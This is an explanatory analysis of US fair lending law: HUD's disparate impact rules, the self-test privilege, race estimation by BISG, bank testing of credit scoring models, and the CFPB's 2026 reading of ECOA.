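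Even so, the defense would have given lenders a reason to test whether their models overstated one group's risk. Such a test is useful because it can help a lender find customers it should want, and some banks already run similar tests for their own purposes. But a lender that expected the accuracy defense to succeed would have had less reason to compare approval rates or look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA).

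### The data clause

In the final rule, HUD kept the part of the 2019 clause stating that nothing in its fair housing regulations requires or encourages firms to collect data about protected groups. It deleted the sentence that would have barred courts from drawing an adverse inference when a firm lacked such data, because that sentence had caused "uncertainty and confusion". HUD said it wanted the rule to be neutral about data collection.

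The new defense was less neutral than the clause, since a firm cannot compare default rates by race without knowing or estimating its borrowers' race. Under the 2019 proposal, a landlord with no race data could have won by buying a standard model. Under the 2020 rule, the same landlord would have needed evidence of outcomes for each group of tenants. Some commenters wanted HUD to go further and encourage firms to monitor their practices for discriminatory effects and explore alternatives. HUD replied that it meant the rule as a legal framework for litigation.

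### What the comparison misses

The lender has no repayment records for the 400 white and 580 Black applicants it refused. Suppose the model gave 100 of the refused Black applicants a 25 percent default risk, but only 15 percent of them would have defaulted. With correct predictions, the lender would have approved them, raising its Black approvals to 520 and its AIR to 0.87. But the error doesn't affect the repayment records of the 1,020 people who got loans, so the lender would pass.

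A lender can look for such errors by buying credit records that show how refused applicants repaid other lenders, or by approving a random sample of people below its cutoff. Both cost money, and the second also leads to some extra defaults. The words "or would not" in the regulation may have allowed lenders to use this kind of evidence, but the regulation did not require it. A lender whose data on approved borrowers already supported its defense had little reason to pay for results that might undermine it.

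Defaults can also result from the loan's terms. On a 30-year mortgage of $250,000, raising the interest rate from 6 to 8 percent raises the monthly payment from about $1,499 to $1,834, or 22 percent. If a lender charges Black borrowers the higher rate, some will default because of the payment. A model trained on those loans will predict more defaults among similar borrowers, and if the lender keeps charging them more, the prediction will come true. HUD justified the defense by pointing to risk factors "outside the defendant's control", but the lender sets the interest rates it charges.

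The strength of this objection depends on the size of the price gap. The gap of 5.3 basis points that Bartlett and colleagues found in home purchase loans would add less than $9 to that monthly payment, far too little to explain a four-percentage-point difference in defaults. The objection is stronger where lenders steered one group into much more expensive products.

A crude model can also meet the accuracy standard. A lender might score each applicant by the average default rate in the applicant's ZIP code and ignore income and debts. If Black and white residents of each ZIP code default equally often, its predictions will be accurate on average for both groups. The lender will still reject every reliable borrower in a high-default area, and more Black applicants than white ones if more Black applicants live in such areas.

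A plaintiff could challenge that lender by proposing a model based on individual finances, so the exception for alternatives mattered. *HUD Issues Final Rule on Disparate Impact* (2020), from CDIA, the trade association for credit reporting companies, predicted that suits over scoring models would ultimately depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative could match the model's predictive ability. The exception would have kept that question open, but the plaintiff would have had to build the better model. Its wording was also awkward, because an alternative that approves more Black applicants does not produce "the same outcome" in the ordinary sense. The phrase only works if it means equally good predictions.

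Commenters also pointed out that whether an alternative counts as less discriminatory can depend on which ratio is used. If the example lender loosened its standard until it approved 90 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants, its AIR would improve from 0.70 to 0.89, but its ratio of Black to white refusal rates would worsen from 1.45 to 2.0. HUD left the choice of ratio to the courts.

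### The case for judging a model by its accuracy

A lender has a legitimate interest in knowing who will repay. When two groups differ in actual risk, a lender that scores everyone accurately and applies one cutoff will usually approve them at different rates. To equalize its approvals, the example lender would have to lend to 180 more Black applicants whose predicted risk is above its cutoff, or refuse 180 white applicants it expects to repay. At a 25 percent default rate, 45 of the 180 additional borrowers would default, and some would lose their homes. Using separate cutoffs for each race to do either would also be disparate treatment.

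An adverse impact ratio of 0.70 could result from a biased model or from differences in risk among the lender's applicants. Comparing the model's predictions with actual results can help tell these apart. The comparison is also harder to manipulate than a review of inputs, because half of it depends on whether borrowers repay. These are good reasons to admit such evidence in court.

These arguments are weaker as reasons for a separate defense because defendants could already raise them under the 2013 test, as several commenters told HUD. At the second step of that test, a lender can use its default records to prove that the model is necessary to limit losses. The plaintiff may then offer an alternative.

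The rest of the 2020 rule made that exchange much easier for defendants. It kept the 2019 proposal's heavier burdens on plaintiffs, including the five elements they had to allege at the outset. A lender only had to produce evidence that its model "advances a valid interest". *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination in Housing*, from the Washington think tank New America, called these hurdles potentially insurmountable for people harmed by biased algorithms. The rule also limited penalties. In administrative cases based only on disparate impact, HUD would seek civil penalties only if the defendant had been found liable for another kind of housing discrimination in the previous five years. These provisions would have lowered a lender's expected liability, and therefore the value of testing.

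### The injunction

Fair housing groups sued HUD in federal courts in Massachusetts, California and Connecticut. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and Housing Works filed their case four days after the rule was published. On October 25, 2020, the day before the rule was to take effect, Judge Mastroianni's *Memorandum and Order Regarding Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) postponed the whole rule and barred HUD from enforcing it.

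Mastroianni found that the plaintiffs were likely to show that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a rule that an agency has not adequately explained. HUD had given two main reasons for its changes. The first was to bring the regulation into line with the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. Mastroianni thought both sides had exaggerated on this point. The requirement to allege that a practice was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" did borrow the Supreme Court's words, and one federal appeals court already required something similar. But he knew of no judicial decision containing the prediction defense or several other new provisions, and he wrote that the changes "run the risk of effectively neutering disparate impact liability". HUD's second reason was clarity, but he found that undefined terms and "perplexing defenses" made the regulation less clear.

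The order does not establish that accuracy is a bad defense. The judge faulted HUD's explanation, mentioned the prediction defense only briefly, and did not examine how a court would compare predictions with outcomes. He also did not decide the plaintiffs' argument that HUD adopted the defense without giving the public a chance to comment on it.

No higher court ruled on these questions either. HUD appealed in December 2020, but after President Biden ordered a review of federal housing policy, the parties agreed to drop the appeal in February 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*. The plaintiffs dismissed the case in February 2024.

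### Back to the 2013 test, and a proposal to remove it

HUD rescinded the 2020 rule and restored the 2013 test in a rule that took effect on May 1, 2023. The 2013 test had governed throughout, so lenders could not use the defense in the 2020 rule. But the 2020 text appeared as the current regulation and had caused confusion, according to HUD's *DE Final Rule Fact Sheet*.

In September 2023, a federal district court rejected a challenge to the 2023 rule, and the challengers appealed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) reports that in December 2025 HUD told the appeals court it intended to reconsider the rule.

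On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete § 100.500 without replacing its test. It cited a 2025 executive order against disparate impact liability and a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, under which courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. It also argued that the regulation no longer reflected current case law. HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60, saying the removal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations.

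On August 10, 2026, HUD published a second proposal in the *Federal Register*, this time to remove disparate impact from a different set of regulations, which apply to organizations that receive HUD funding. HUD described the January proposal as one that "would remove" the Fair Housing Act (FHA) test, so it had not completed that repeal by August. It reopened comments for 60 days, on the new changes only. HUD appears not to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026.

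HUD also made its most direct statement on testing in the August document. It objected that the threat of liability forces organizations to pay for impact analyses, since they may not know about a disparity without investigating. It listed lower compliance costs among the expected benefits of repeal. Critics of the 2019 proposal had worried that firms would stop looking for disparities, and HUD was now presenting part of that effect as a saving.

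### What courts apply without a regulation

If HUD finishes the repeal, courts will still have their precedents, many of them older than the 2013 regulation. When HUD proposed in 2021 to restore that regulation, it cited two 2016 decisions on what the Supreme Court's ruling meant for the three-step test. The appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont held that the justices had implicitly adopted HUD's approach, and the appeals court for the western states described the same three steps.

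Other courts are stricter with plaintiffs. The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas, held in *Ellis v. City of Minneapolis* (2017) that a complaint must allege that the challenged policy is "arbitrary and unnecessary". An applicant rejected by a scoring model would have to allege this before seeing how the model works. The differences between courts could grow without a national regulation, and Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that the act's protections could become harder to enforce.

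A lender with good default records could use them in any of these courts to show that its model serves a real business purpose. Under the three-step test, the plaintiff could still win by identifying a less discriminatory model. The lender might also ask a judge to accept accurate predictions as a complete defense under the FHA itself, but in 2020 Mastroianni could not find any decision that had done so.

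## Race data and the self-test privilege in lending law

A lender needs to know each applicant's group to calculate its adverse impact ratio (AIR). Mortgage lenders generally know, because federal law requires them to ask. Lenders that offer car loans, credit cards or personal loans usually don't, because a federal regulation forbids them to ask. If the lender in the earlier examples had made car loans, it would have had to estimate its applicants' race to find its ratio of 0.70, or ask them under an exception that lets lenders test their own compliance.

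### Which lenders may ask about race

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally bars lenders from recording characteristics that they are not allowed to consider. The act itself left open whether lenders could record them, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Braunstein's (2008) testimony to Congress on behalf of the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulation at the time, adopted the ban in 1977, reasoning that lenders without this information would be less likely to use it unlawfully.

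The Board treated mortgages differently because of frequent and serious allegations of discrimination. The 1977 rule required lenders to record the race or national origin, sex, marital status and age of applicants for loans to buy or refinance a home. These records became public only after 1989, when Congress amended the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975. Covered lenders now report each application along with the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income.

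Bank regulators told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that mortgage data helped them choose which lenders to examine closely (*Fair Lending*, 2008). For other loans, examiners had to guess applicants' race or ethnicity, for instance by treating people with certain surnames as Hispanic. One regional Federal Reserve Bank told the Board that its examiners couldn't conduct thorough fair lending examinations of these loans.

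In 1999 the Board proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily. Industry commenters generally opposed this, fearing that collection would become mandatory. In 2003 the Board kept the ban, reasoning that some lenders might use the data to discriminate and that lenders would collect it inconsistently. The concern about misuse is plausible for credit cards, where the lender rarely meets the applicant, but weaker for loans made face to face. GAO also found no evidence that lenders had used HMDA data to discriminate. Inconsistency matters to a regulator comparing many lenders, but much less to a lender testing its own model.

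The Board made one exception in 2003, allowing lenders to ask about race for a "self-test" of their compliance with ECOA. Lenders may also ask when another law requires it or to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program, which serves people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

A lender that doesn't ask can estimate. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname with the racial makeup of the applicant's neighborhood. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, list uses in lending, health care and the study of voting. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the formula is

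P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place).

Both terms on the right come from census tables. The symbol ∝ means that the products must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 0.2 percent of Black Americans, 0.05 percent of white Americans and 0.02 percent of everyone else have a certain surname, and an applicant with that name lives in a neighborhood that is 30 percent Black and 60 percent white.

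| Group | Share with the surname | Share of the neighborhood | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.0020 | 0.30 | 0.00060 | 65% |
| White | 0.0005 | 0.60 | 0.00030 | 33% |
| Other | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.00002 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.00092, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.00060 / 0.00092 = 0.65. If the same applicant moved to a neighborhood that is 5 percent Black and 90 percent white, that probability would fall to 18 percent. A lender can assign each applicant to the most likely group, or count the applicant in the original neighborhood as 0.65 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

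The method assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each racial group. It also relies on a census list that leaves out surnames with fewer than 100 holders, many of which belong to members of minority groups. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a replacement, reports that BISG mislabels 15.1 percent of people in Florida voter records. It also cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white, as in the second neighborhood above.

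The effect of mislabeling on a measured disparity depends on which applicants are mislabeled. If the example lender makes car loans, and BISG labels a random 15 percent of its 1,000 white applicants as Black and a random 15 percent of its 1,000 Black applicants as white, the group labeled Black contains 850 Black and 150 white applicants. Its approval rate is 0.85 × 42 + 0.15 × 60 = 44.7 percent, and the rate for the group labeled white is 57.3 percent. The measured AIR is therefore 0.78, although the true ratio is 0.70.

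The error can also go the other way. Suppose BISG labels every white applicant correctly but labels 150 affluent Black applicants as white, and the lender approved 90 of those 150. The remaining 850 Black applicants have an approval rate of 38.8 percent, against 60 percent for the group labeled white, so the measured ratio is 0.65.

Studies have found that estimating race by proxy can either understate or overstate disparities. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) warns that the standard methods often understate disparities even when BISG predicts race well overall. *STRATA* reports that Greenwald and colleagues found BISG errors biased the measured approval gap in small-business lending by up to 43 percent. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) says this bias understated the gap relative to race labels based on images, but notes that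 other studies using BISG have often overstated disparities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) emphasizes that a larger sample does not remove the bias, because it is systematic.

Several of these papers offer corrections, so BISG is still useful, and for a lender with no other race data it is far better than not looking. But a lender that measures a ratio of 0.82 with it can't be confident that the true figure is above 0.80. The lender can also choose its method after seeing which one gives the most favorable result.

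### How the self-test privilege works

In 1996 Congress gave lenders a privilege for the results of certain voluntary tests, under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act (FHA). The Board wrote the details for ECOA in the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997), and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a matching rule for the FHA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, sets out the current conditions in the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. Under the ECOA rule, a lender has to pass five steps:

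1. **The test is voluntary.** Data that a law or a regulator requires the lender to collect does not qualify.
2. **Its purpose is to check compliance with ECOA.** A customer satisfaction survey that happens to uncover discrimination does not qualify.
3. **It creates new information.** The lender could not have derived the data from loan files, application files or other records of credit transactions.
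4. **The lender corrects likely violations.** If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender has to take action reasonably likely to remedy its cause and effect. A test that finds nothing is also privileged.
5. **The lender keeps the records and keeps the results to itself.** It has to retain the records for 25 months.

The corrective action has to match what the test finds. A lender that identifies a specific applicant whose rights it probably violated has to offer that person relief, such as the loan or compensation. It doesn't have to search old files for other victims. Lenders had asked the Board to accept any repair they chose in good faith, but the Board refused because lenders would then have decided for themselves whether the privilege applied.

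A lender loses the privilege by voluntarily disclosing any of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public, or by using them in its defense. It also loses the privilege if it can't produce the records needed to show that it met the conditions. It keeps the privilege if it shares results with an outside compliance consultant or mentions that the test took place.

While the privilege lasts, neither agencies nor applicants can use the results in an ECOA examination, investigation or lawsuit. They can still learn that the lender ran a test, when and by what method. They can also use the results to set a penalty or remedy once a court has found a violation or the lender has admitted one. The privilege does not apply to a suit brought only under a state's fair lending law.

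The corrective action condition limits how much the privilege encourages testing. A lender that leaves a likely violation in place loses the privilege, so it would not help the earlier lender that avoided testing because it might find a problem too expensive to repair. The privilege is more useful to a lender that will repair the model but fears that applicants it has already refused will use the test against it.

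### Matched testers and loan files

Suppose a bank wants to know whether it discriminates in mortgage lending. It hires 100 pairs of testers, each made up of a Black and a white tester with the same invented income, debts and credit history. The testers separately ask loan officers about a mortgage. Officers favor the white tester in 18 pairs, favor the Black tester in 6 and treat both testers alike in the other 76. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 44 tries. The bank's files contained none of this information, so the self-test privilege covers the results if the bank corrects the problem.

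The other bank runs a regression on 2,000 of its own applications, comparing Black and white applicants with the same credit scores, incomes and debts. It finds that Black applicants are five percentage points less likely to get a loan. The privilege does not cover this result, because the bank derived it from existing files, including race data that HMDA required it to collect. The privilege also would not cover the result if a car lender used BISG, since the lender would take surnames and addresses from its application files.

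Testers can detect discouragement that loan files miss, because someone whom a loan officer discourages at the first meeting may never apply. The Board chose its definition partly to encourage lenders to check this stage. But matched testers reveal almost nothing about a scoring model that ignores race. Two testers with identical finances get identical scores, so every pair would match even if the model had an AIR of 0.70.

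The regression can also miss the problem if it controls for every input the model uses, because a model treats identical files the same way. To find the model's disparate impact, the bank has to compare approval rates without those controls and then look for alternative models. That work uses loan files, so the results are not privileged, even though for scoring models it is more informative than the test the privilege covers.

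A bank might try to qualify for the privilege by scoring fictitious applications, since the CFPB's official commentary lets lenders have testers submit them. If the fictitious applicants resembled the bank's real ones, an opponent could argue that the bank might have learned the same thing from its files.

The 2003 exception gives car and credit card lenders a better option. A lender could ask applicants their race as part of a self-test, keep the answers from the staff who make credit decisions, and compare approval rates. The answers would be new information, so the comparison would have a good claim to the privilege, and it would avoid BISG's errors. Mortgage lenders can't do this because the law already requires them to collect the data.

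### Why regulators kept the privilege narrow

Most lenders that commented in 1997 wanted the privilege to cover reviews of loan files, which they considered the most effective way to monitor compliance. They pointed out that testers are expensive and of little use for credit cards, car loans or lenders with no retail offices. Civil rights groups wanted a narrow privilege. They argued that examinations and the threat of lawsuits already gave lenders enough reason to review their files, and that plaintiffs needed the information.

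The bank regulators sided with the civil rights groups. They said most large banks already reviewed their files without a privilege and often shared the results with examiners. Under a broader privilege, banks would probably have kept reviewing files but stopped sharing the results, because disclosing them to an agency would have let private plaintiffs obtain them too. The Board favored letting lenders share results with regulators without losing the privilege. HUD thought the law did not permit this, and the two agencies had to write similar rules.

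The regulators had good reason to expect the banks they examined to keep doing file reviews. They had less reason to expect this of finance companies and car dealers, many of which, Braunstein noted, faced no regular fair lending examinations. These lenders had a weaker incentive to test, so a broader privilege might have affected them more.

### How often lenders have used it

The Board estimated that about 90 of the 1,005 state-chartered banks it supervised would run a qualifying test every two years, or 45 a year. That estimate was probably too high. When GAO asked in 2008, federal bank regulators generally said that very few lenders, if any, used the self-test, and banking trade associations knew of none. Bank representatives thought regulators or the public might get hold of the results despite the privilege.

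This evidence is old and comes from interviews, and it doesn't show how much each feature of the rule discouraged lenders. The narrow definition, the duty to correct violations and the risk of losing the privilege could all have contributed. Lenders can instead test through their lawyers and claim attorney-client privilege, which does not require them to fix what they find.

### The 2026 changes

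The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April, kept the self-test privilege and the general ban on asking about race. But it amended Regulation B to state, as of July 21, 2026, that ECOA does not authorize disparate impact claims. A test qualifies for the privilege only if the lender designed it to check compliance with ECOA or the regulation. A car lender that compares approval rates to look for disparate impact may now have trouble qualifying, at least before a court that shares the CFPB's reading of the act.

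The April rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants so that it covers only statements of intent to discriminate. Some of what matched testers find at a first meeting may no longer be a violation, so the lender would not have to correct it to keep the privilege. The rule also added restrictions on special purpose credit programs run by for-profit lenders, which further reduced lenders' opportunities to ask about race.

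Small-business lending will eventually have its own data, because in 2010 Congress told lenders to collect and report data on credit applications from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities. Until then, researchers had relied mainly on a Federal Reserve survey of borrowers. GAO reviewed two studies of the survey's 1998 data, which found that lenders turned down Black-owned businesses about twice as often as white-owned ones. The survey did not cover lenders, so it could not show which of them had this disparity.

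The CFPB adopted detailed requirements in 2023, but lawsuits and extensions delayed them. In May 2026 it cut them back in *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A lender must report only if it made at least 1,000 covered loans in each of two consecutive years, up from 100. The rule covers businesses with annual revenue of $1 million or less, down from $5 million. Compliance starts on January 1, 2028.

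Lenders that meet the threshold will have demographic data on business owners, so they will be able to compare approval rates without BISG. But the revised rule no longer makes them report prices or reasons for denial, so outsiders can't use the data to check for disparities in interest rates. The privilege will not protect the required data, because collecting it is not voluntary. Smaller lenders remain subject to Regulation B's general ban on collecting such data and to its exceptions.

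The CFPB compares this approach to HMDA, which also began with few data points and grew over 50 years. That is a reasonable precedent, although Congress did not provide public access to mortgage data on race until 1989. The CFPB has not decided how much of the small-business data to publish and expects to make a proposal after the first year of collection. GAO reported to Congress that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis counted lower "reputational risks" from public analysis of the data as a benefit to lenders.

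## Bank testing under examination and after the 2026 change in credit law

Few lenders, if any, seem to have used the self-test privilege, yet banks routinely test their scoring models. For a 2026 study, Black and colleagues interviewed the people who do this testing about what they measure and why. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so they cover testing done when lenders believed federal examiners expected it.

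### Who took part

The researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners through their professional networks and referrals from earlier contacts. Thirty-five, from dozens of organizations, agreed to be interviewed. Ten were engineers, eight worked for third parties such as vendors, seven were lawyers and six were regulators. The other four had backgrounds in two of these groups. Each interview lasted up to an hour, and the researchers promised not to publish participants' names or employers.

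The study's interviews included no one from a smaller financial institution or a state regulator. People who agree to discuss fair lending with academics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and they have legal and personal reasons to describe their employers kindly. The study is therefore good evidence of the range of practices at larger lenders but weak evidence of how common each practice is. One of its lead researchers, Koepke, had co-written Upturn's comments opposing the defenses that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in 2019. That history does not seem to have softened the findings, several of which reflect poorly on the supervisory system that the study recommends as a model.

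### What banks measure

A bank usually starts by rating each model's risk, with higher ratings for models that affect customers more directly. Models that approve or price loans tend to get the most thorough review.

The review starts with the inputs. Staff remove protected characteristics and obvious proxies, ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and often calculate its correlation with a protected characteristic. A former regulator had seen banks sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Modelers could use the green variables, had to justify the yellow ones with further analysis and could not use the red ones. HUD's first defense in 2019 would have rewarded a similar review. As in the five-input example, a model can pass such a review and still have an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.70.

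For riskier models, banks also test outcomes by calculating the AIR and often two other figures. The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It was 0.45 for the five-input model. The marginal effect is how much group membership changes the chance of approval. For the example lender, it is 18 percentage points before any controls. Staff then check whether the gap is statistically and practically significant, but banks disagree about how large a gap should lead to more work.

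One lawyer's bank judged its models by a different standard. It rated a model as low risk if the default rates the model predicted for each group were in line with that group's historic default rates. HUD's blocked 2020 defense relied on nearly the same comparison. No court had accepted this comparison as a complete defense, but the bank already treated it as sufficient. The comparison can't show whether another model would predict defaults equally well and approve more Black applicants.

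The tests cover fewer groups than the law protects. One engineer said the tests mostly dealt with race and sex, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) also protects people by age, religion, national origin, marital status and receipt of public assistance. Firms had little interest in developing tests for these groups because regulators seemed satisfied without them. Missing data is another obstacle. Banks can estimate race from names and addresses, and a CFPB white paper on that method reassured them that regulators would accept it, but they have no established equivalent for most other characteristics. According to Black and colleagues, regulators' acceptance of estimates also gave banks a reason to avoid asking borrowers their race, even where the law would have let them.

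Practices varied so widely that one participant, who had worked as both an engineer and a regulator, doubted having seen two institutions test in exactly the same way. Some lenders compared thousands of candidate models, while one lawyer's firm often ran no statistical tests on a model if its inputs were ordinary credit data or answers from the application form. The lawyer said the firm was unsure what it would change in response to a bad result and that regulators' expectations were unclear. This is a poor reason to skip the test, because the firm can't know whether it has anything to change until it runs one. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report showed that scores built on ordinary credit data can differ substantially between groups.

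### What happens after a bad result

When a test shows a disparity, many banks remove one input, retrain the model, put the input back and repeat with the next one. Participants called this drop-one analysis, and it was the main or only method many of them mentioned. It rarely reduces the disparity much. In the five-input model, each input contributes equally to the gap. If white approvals stay at 60 percent, removing any one input raises the Black approval rate from 42 to 44 percent. The lender would have to remove three of the five to reach an AIR of 0.80, and would lose most of its information about default. Replacing two inputs with equally predictive ones that did not differ between the groups raised the Black approval rate to 49 percent, but drop-one analysis does not test replacements.

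Banks also tend to keep the people who build models away from the people who test them. The modelers can't see applicants' race, and in several accounts they couldn't see the test results either. One engineer said the testing team would tell the modelers to change a model without telling them what was wrong with it, and the two teams would go back and forth until something passed. Another engineer could not persuade colleagues to consider fairness while they were designing the model, and eventually left the company partly for this reason.

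Lenders maintain this separation because they worry that using race data to shrink a disparity will be called disparate treatment. Whether the law forbids this is disputed, and Black and colleagues think many lenders are too cautious. Some banks compromise. At one, modelers could submit a draft model to an automatic tool that returned a basic estimate of the disparity. The bank limited the number of submissions because a modeler who tried 150 versions could in effect infer the demographic data from the results. That limit is understandable, but it also restricts the search for a better model.

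Then the business side has to accept the repair, and participants reported that many modeling teams refused to give up any accuracy. One common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, captures how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. If the current model had a KS of 0.50, some modelers would reject an alternative at 0.49. Yet according to one participant, the same firms might let a model in use lose 2.5 or 5 percent of its performance before retraining it. It is hard to see why a firm that tolerates such a loss through neglect should reject one that comes with fewer wrongful refusals.

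The fair lending team only gives advice. An executive may decide that a fairer model costs too much and accept the legal risk of the existing one. This is the choice in the first section's calculation, where a lender that finds a disparity compares the repair cost r with its exposure L + k. Seven participants described some version of this choice. The formula is crude, but companies appear to reason this way.

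### Why banks test

One participant, a lawyer, said the bank would not do the reviews without the legal risk. A third-party participant who had worked in insurance had not seen regular bias testing there and expected none until someone required it.

Examination was the legal risk that mattered most to them, far more than lawsuits. The same lawyer said the bank searched for less discriminatory models and documented the searches "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of litigation. Lawsuits and enforcement still had some influence. Another lawyer said a fair lending team would use news of a settlement to argue to colleagues for higher standards.

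Examinations work better than lawsuits here partly because applicants rarely know that they have a claim. An applicant rejected by a model sees one decision and can't compare it with thousands of others. The federal agency that enforces employment law acts almost entirely on complaints from people in that position, while a bank examiner can ask for the comparison without waiting for a complaint.

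In the first section's calculation, a lender with $0.9 million at stake saved $0.13 million by not testing. An examiner needs to apply only a little pressure to change that decision. If the examiner expects to see a test, a lender without one has to answer the examiner's criticism and catch up under supervision, whether or not its model has a disparity. The lender will test if that would cost more than $0.13 million. An examination is also nearly certain, whereas a lender faces a lawsuit only if somebody notices the disparity and sues.

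One lawyer also said that testing without a legal mandate can add to a firm's legal risk. In the calculation this is k, the extra exposure from having a record of what the lender knew. A bank under examination accepts k because an examiner will ask for the record anyway. An insurer or finance company that nobody examines takes on the extra exposure without any benefit.

### What unclear expectations allowed

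Examiners expected tests, but participants said the examiners never explained exactly which ones. Several participants wanted the CFPB to give a figure for how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity.

Some firms used their freedom to choose testing methods well. One engineer's company searched through as many alternative models as its budget allowed and measured each one's disparity only after training it, which its lawyers accepted. Another company had moved to a newer machine learning method that the engineer considered far more effective than removing inputs. If regulators had written a list of approved methods ten years earlier, it would probably have included drop-one analysis but not these methods.

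Other firms took the same freedom as permission to do very little. A participant with experience on both sides said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search, and that this was very different from wanting to find a better model. Much of the work went into a memo, report or slide deck explaining to the regulator why the bank should keep a model despite its disparity. It typically listed the model's variables, accuracy and test results, along with any fairer models the bank had found and its reasons for rejecting them. Some banks didn't look for another model and were comfortable arguing that everyone in the industry used the same approach.

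A memo of this kind gives the lender a third choice besides repairing the model and accepting the full exposure. Suppose the memo costs $0.05 million and a regulator who accepts it reduces the remaining exposure to $0.5 million. The total is less than the cost of a $1 million repair, so the lender writes the memo and keeps the model. The lender still has to run the test before it can write the memo. The memo also records that a fairer model existed and what the bank thought it would cost, which is more than most outsiders learn about a scoring model. A supervisor who wanted more repairs could have gotten them by accepting fewer of these memos.

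Examiners' discretion had another weakness, which Black and colleagues point out. A new administration can stop using it without changing any law.

### The federal retreat

In a spring 2025 memo, the CFPB announced that it would no longer conduct reviews or enforcement for redlining (avoiding lending in minority neighborhoods) or bias on statistical evidence alone. Since disparate impact cases start from statistics, this essentially ended the CFPB's disparate impact reviews.

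President Trump's Executive Order 14281 followed in April. It declared a policy of ending disparate impact liability in all contexts "to the maximum degree possible", a phrase the CFPB later quoted. It also told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include such liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). An executive order can't amend a statute, and private plaintiffs kept whatever rights they had. But the president can direct what federal examiners look for, and banks had said that examination was the part of the system they cared about most.

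In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its examination handbook and told its examiners to stop reviewing for it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) places the CFPB's rule at the end of a series of steps to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement. This order matters for measuring the rule's effect, because by the time the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, a bank's examiner might not have asked about disparate impact for a year or more.

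### The CFPB's reading of the credit law

The CFPB proposed its rule in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. *Democratic AGs Urge CFPB to Retain Rules Preventing Credit Discrimination*, in the State AG Report, describes a comment from 21 Democratic state attorneys general. The CFPB adopted the proposal without changes and answered the policy objections by saying that "policy cannot override the law", so its case for the rule depends on how it reads ECOA.

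The CFPB's main argument is about ECOA's wording. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court said that courts must read an antidiscrimination law to cover disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act (FHA) refers to a consequence when it bans actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA prohibits discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no reference to consequences in that phrase or anywhere else in the act.

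Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress wrote ECOA soon afterward. They add that courts weighing punitive damages under ECOA must consider whether the lender's violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. The damages argument is stronger, though a defender of the rule could reply that the provision refers to how deliberate the lender's conduct was.

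The harder problem for the CFPB is Section 805 of the FHA, which covers mortgage lending. It bans discrimination "because of" race, with no phrase about consequences, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this holding and relied on a 1979 case about a school funding law that placed a clause on discrimination right beside one that expressly referred to results. ECOA has no such neighboring clause. This distinction is reasonable, and a court could accept it. But the court would also have to accept that a bank's mortgage model is subject to disparate impact claims under the FHA while near-identical words in ECOA exclude them for the same bank's car loans.

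The CFPB gives less weight to the act's legislative history, which mostly favors opponents of the rule. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board relied on that report when it added disparate impact to Regulation B in 1977. The CFPB considers this the original mistake because the Board never analyzed the statutory text. Supporters of the rule also noted that the report came two years after Congress first wrote the operative words. In the opponents' favor, Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination and passed neither.

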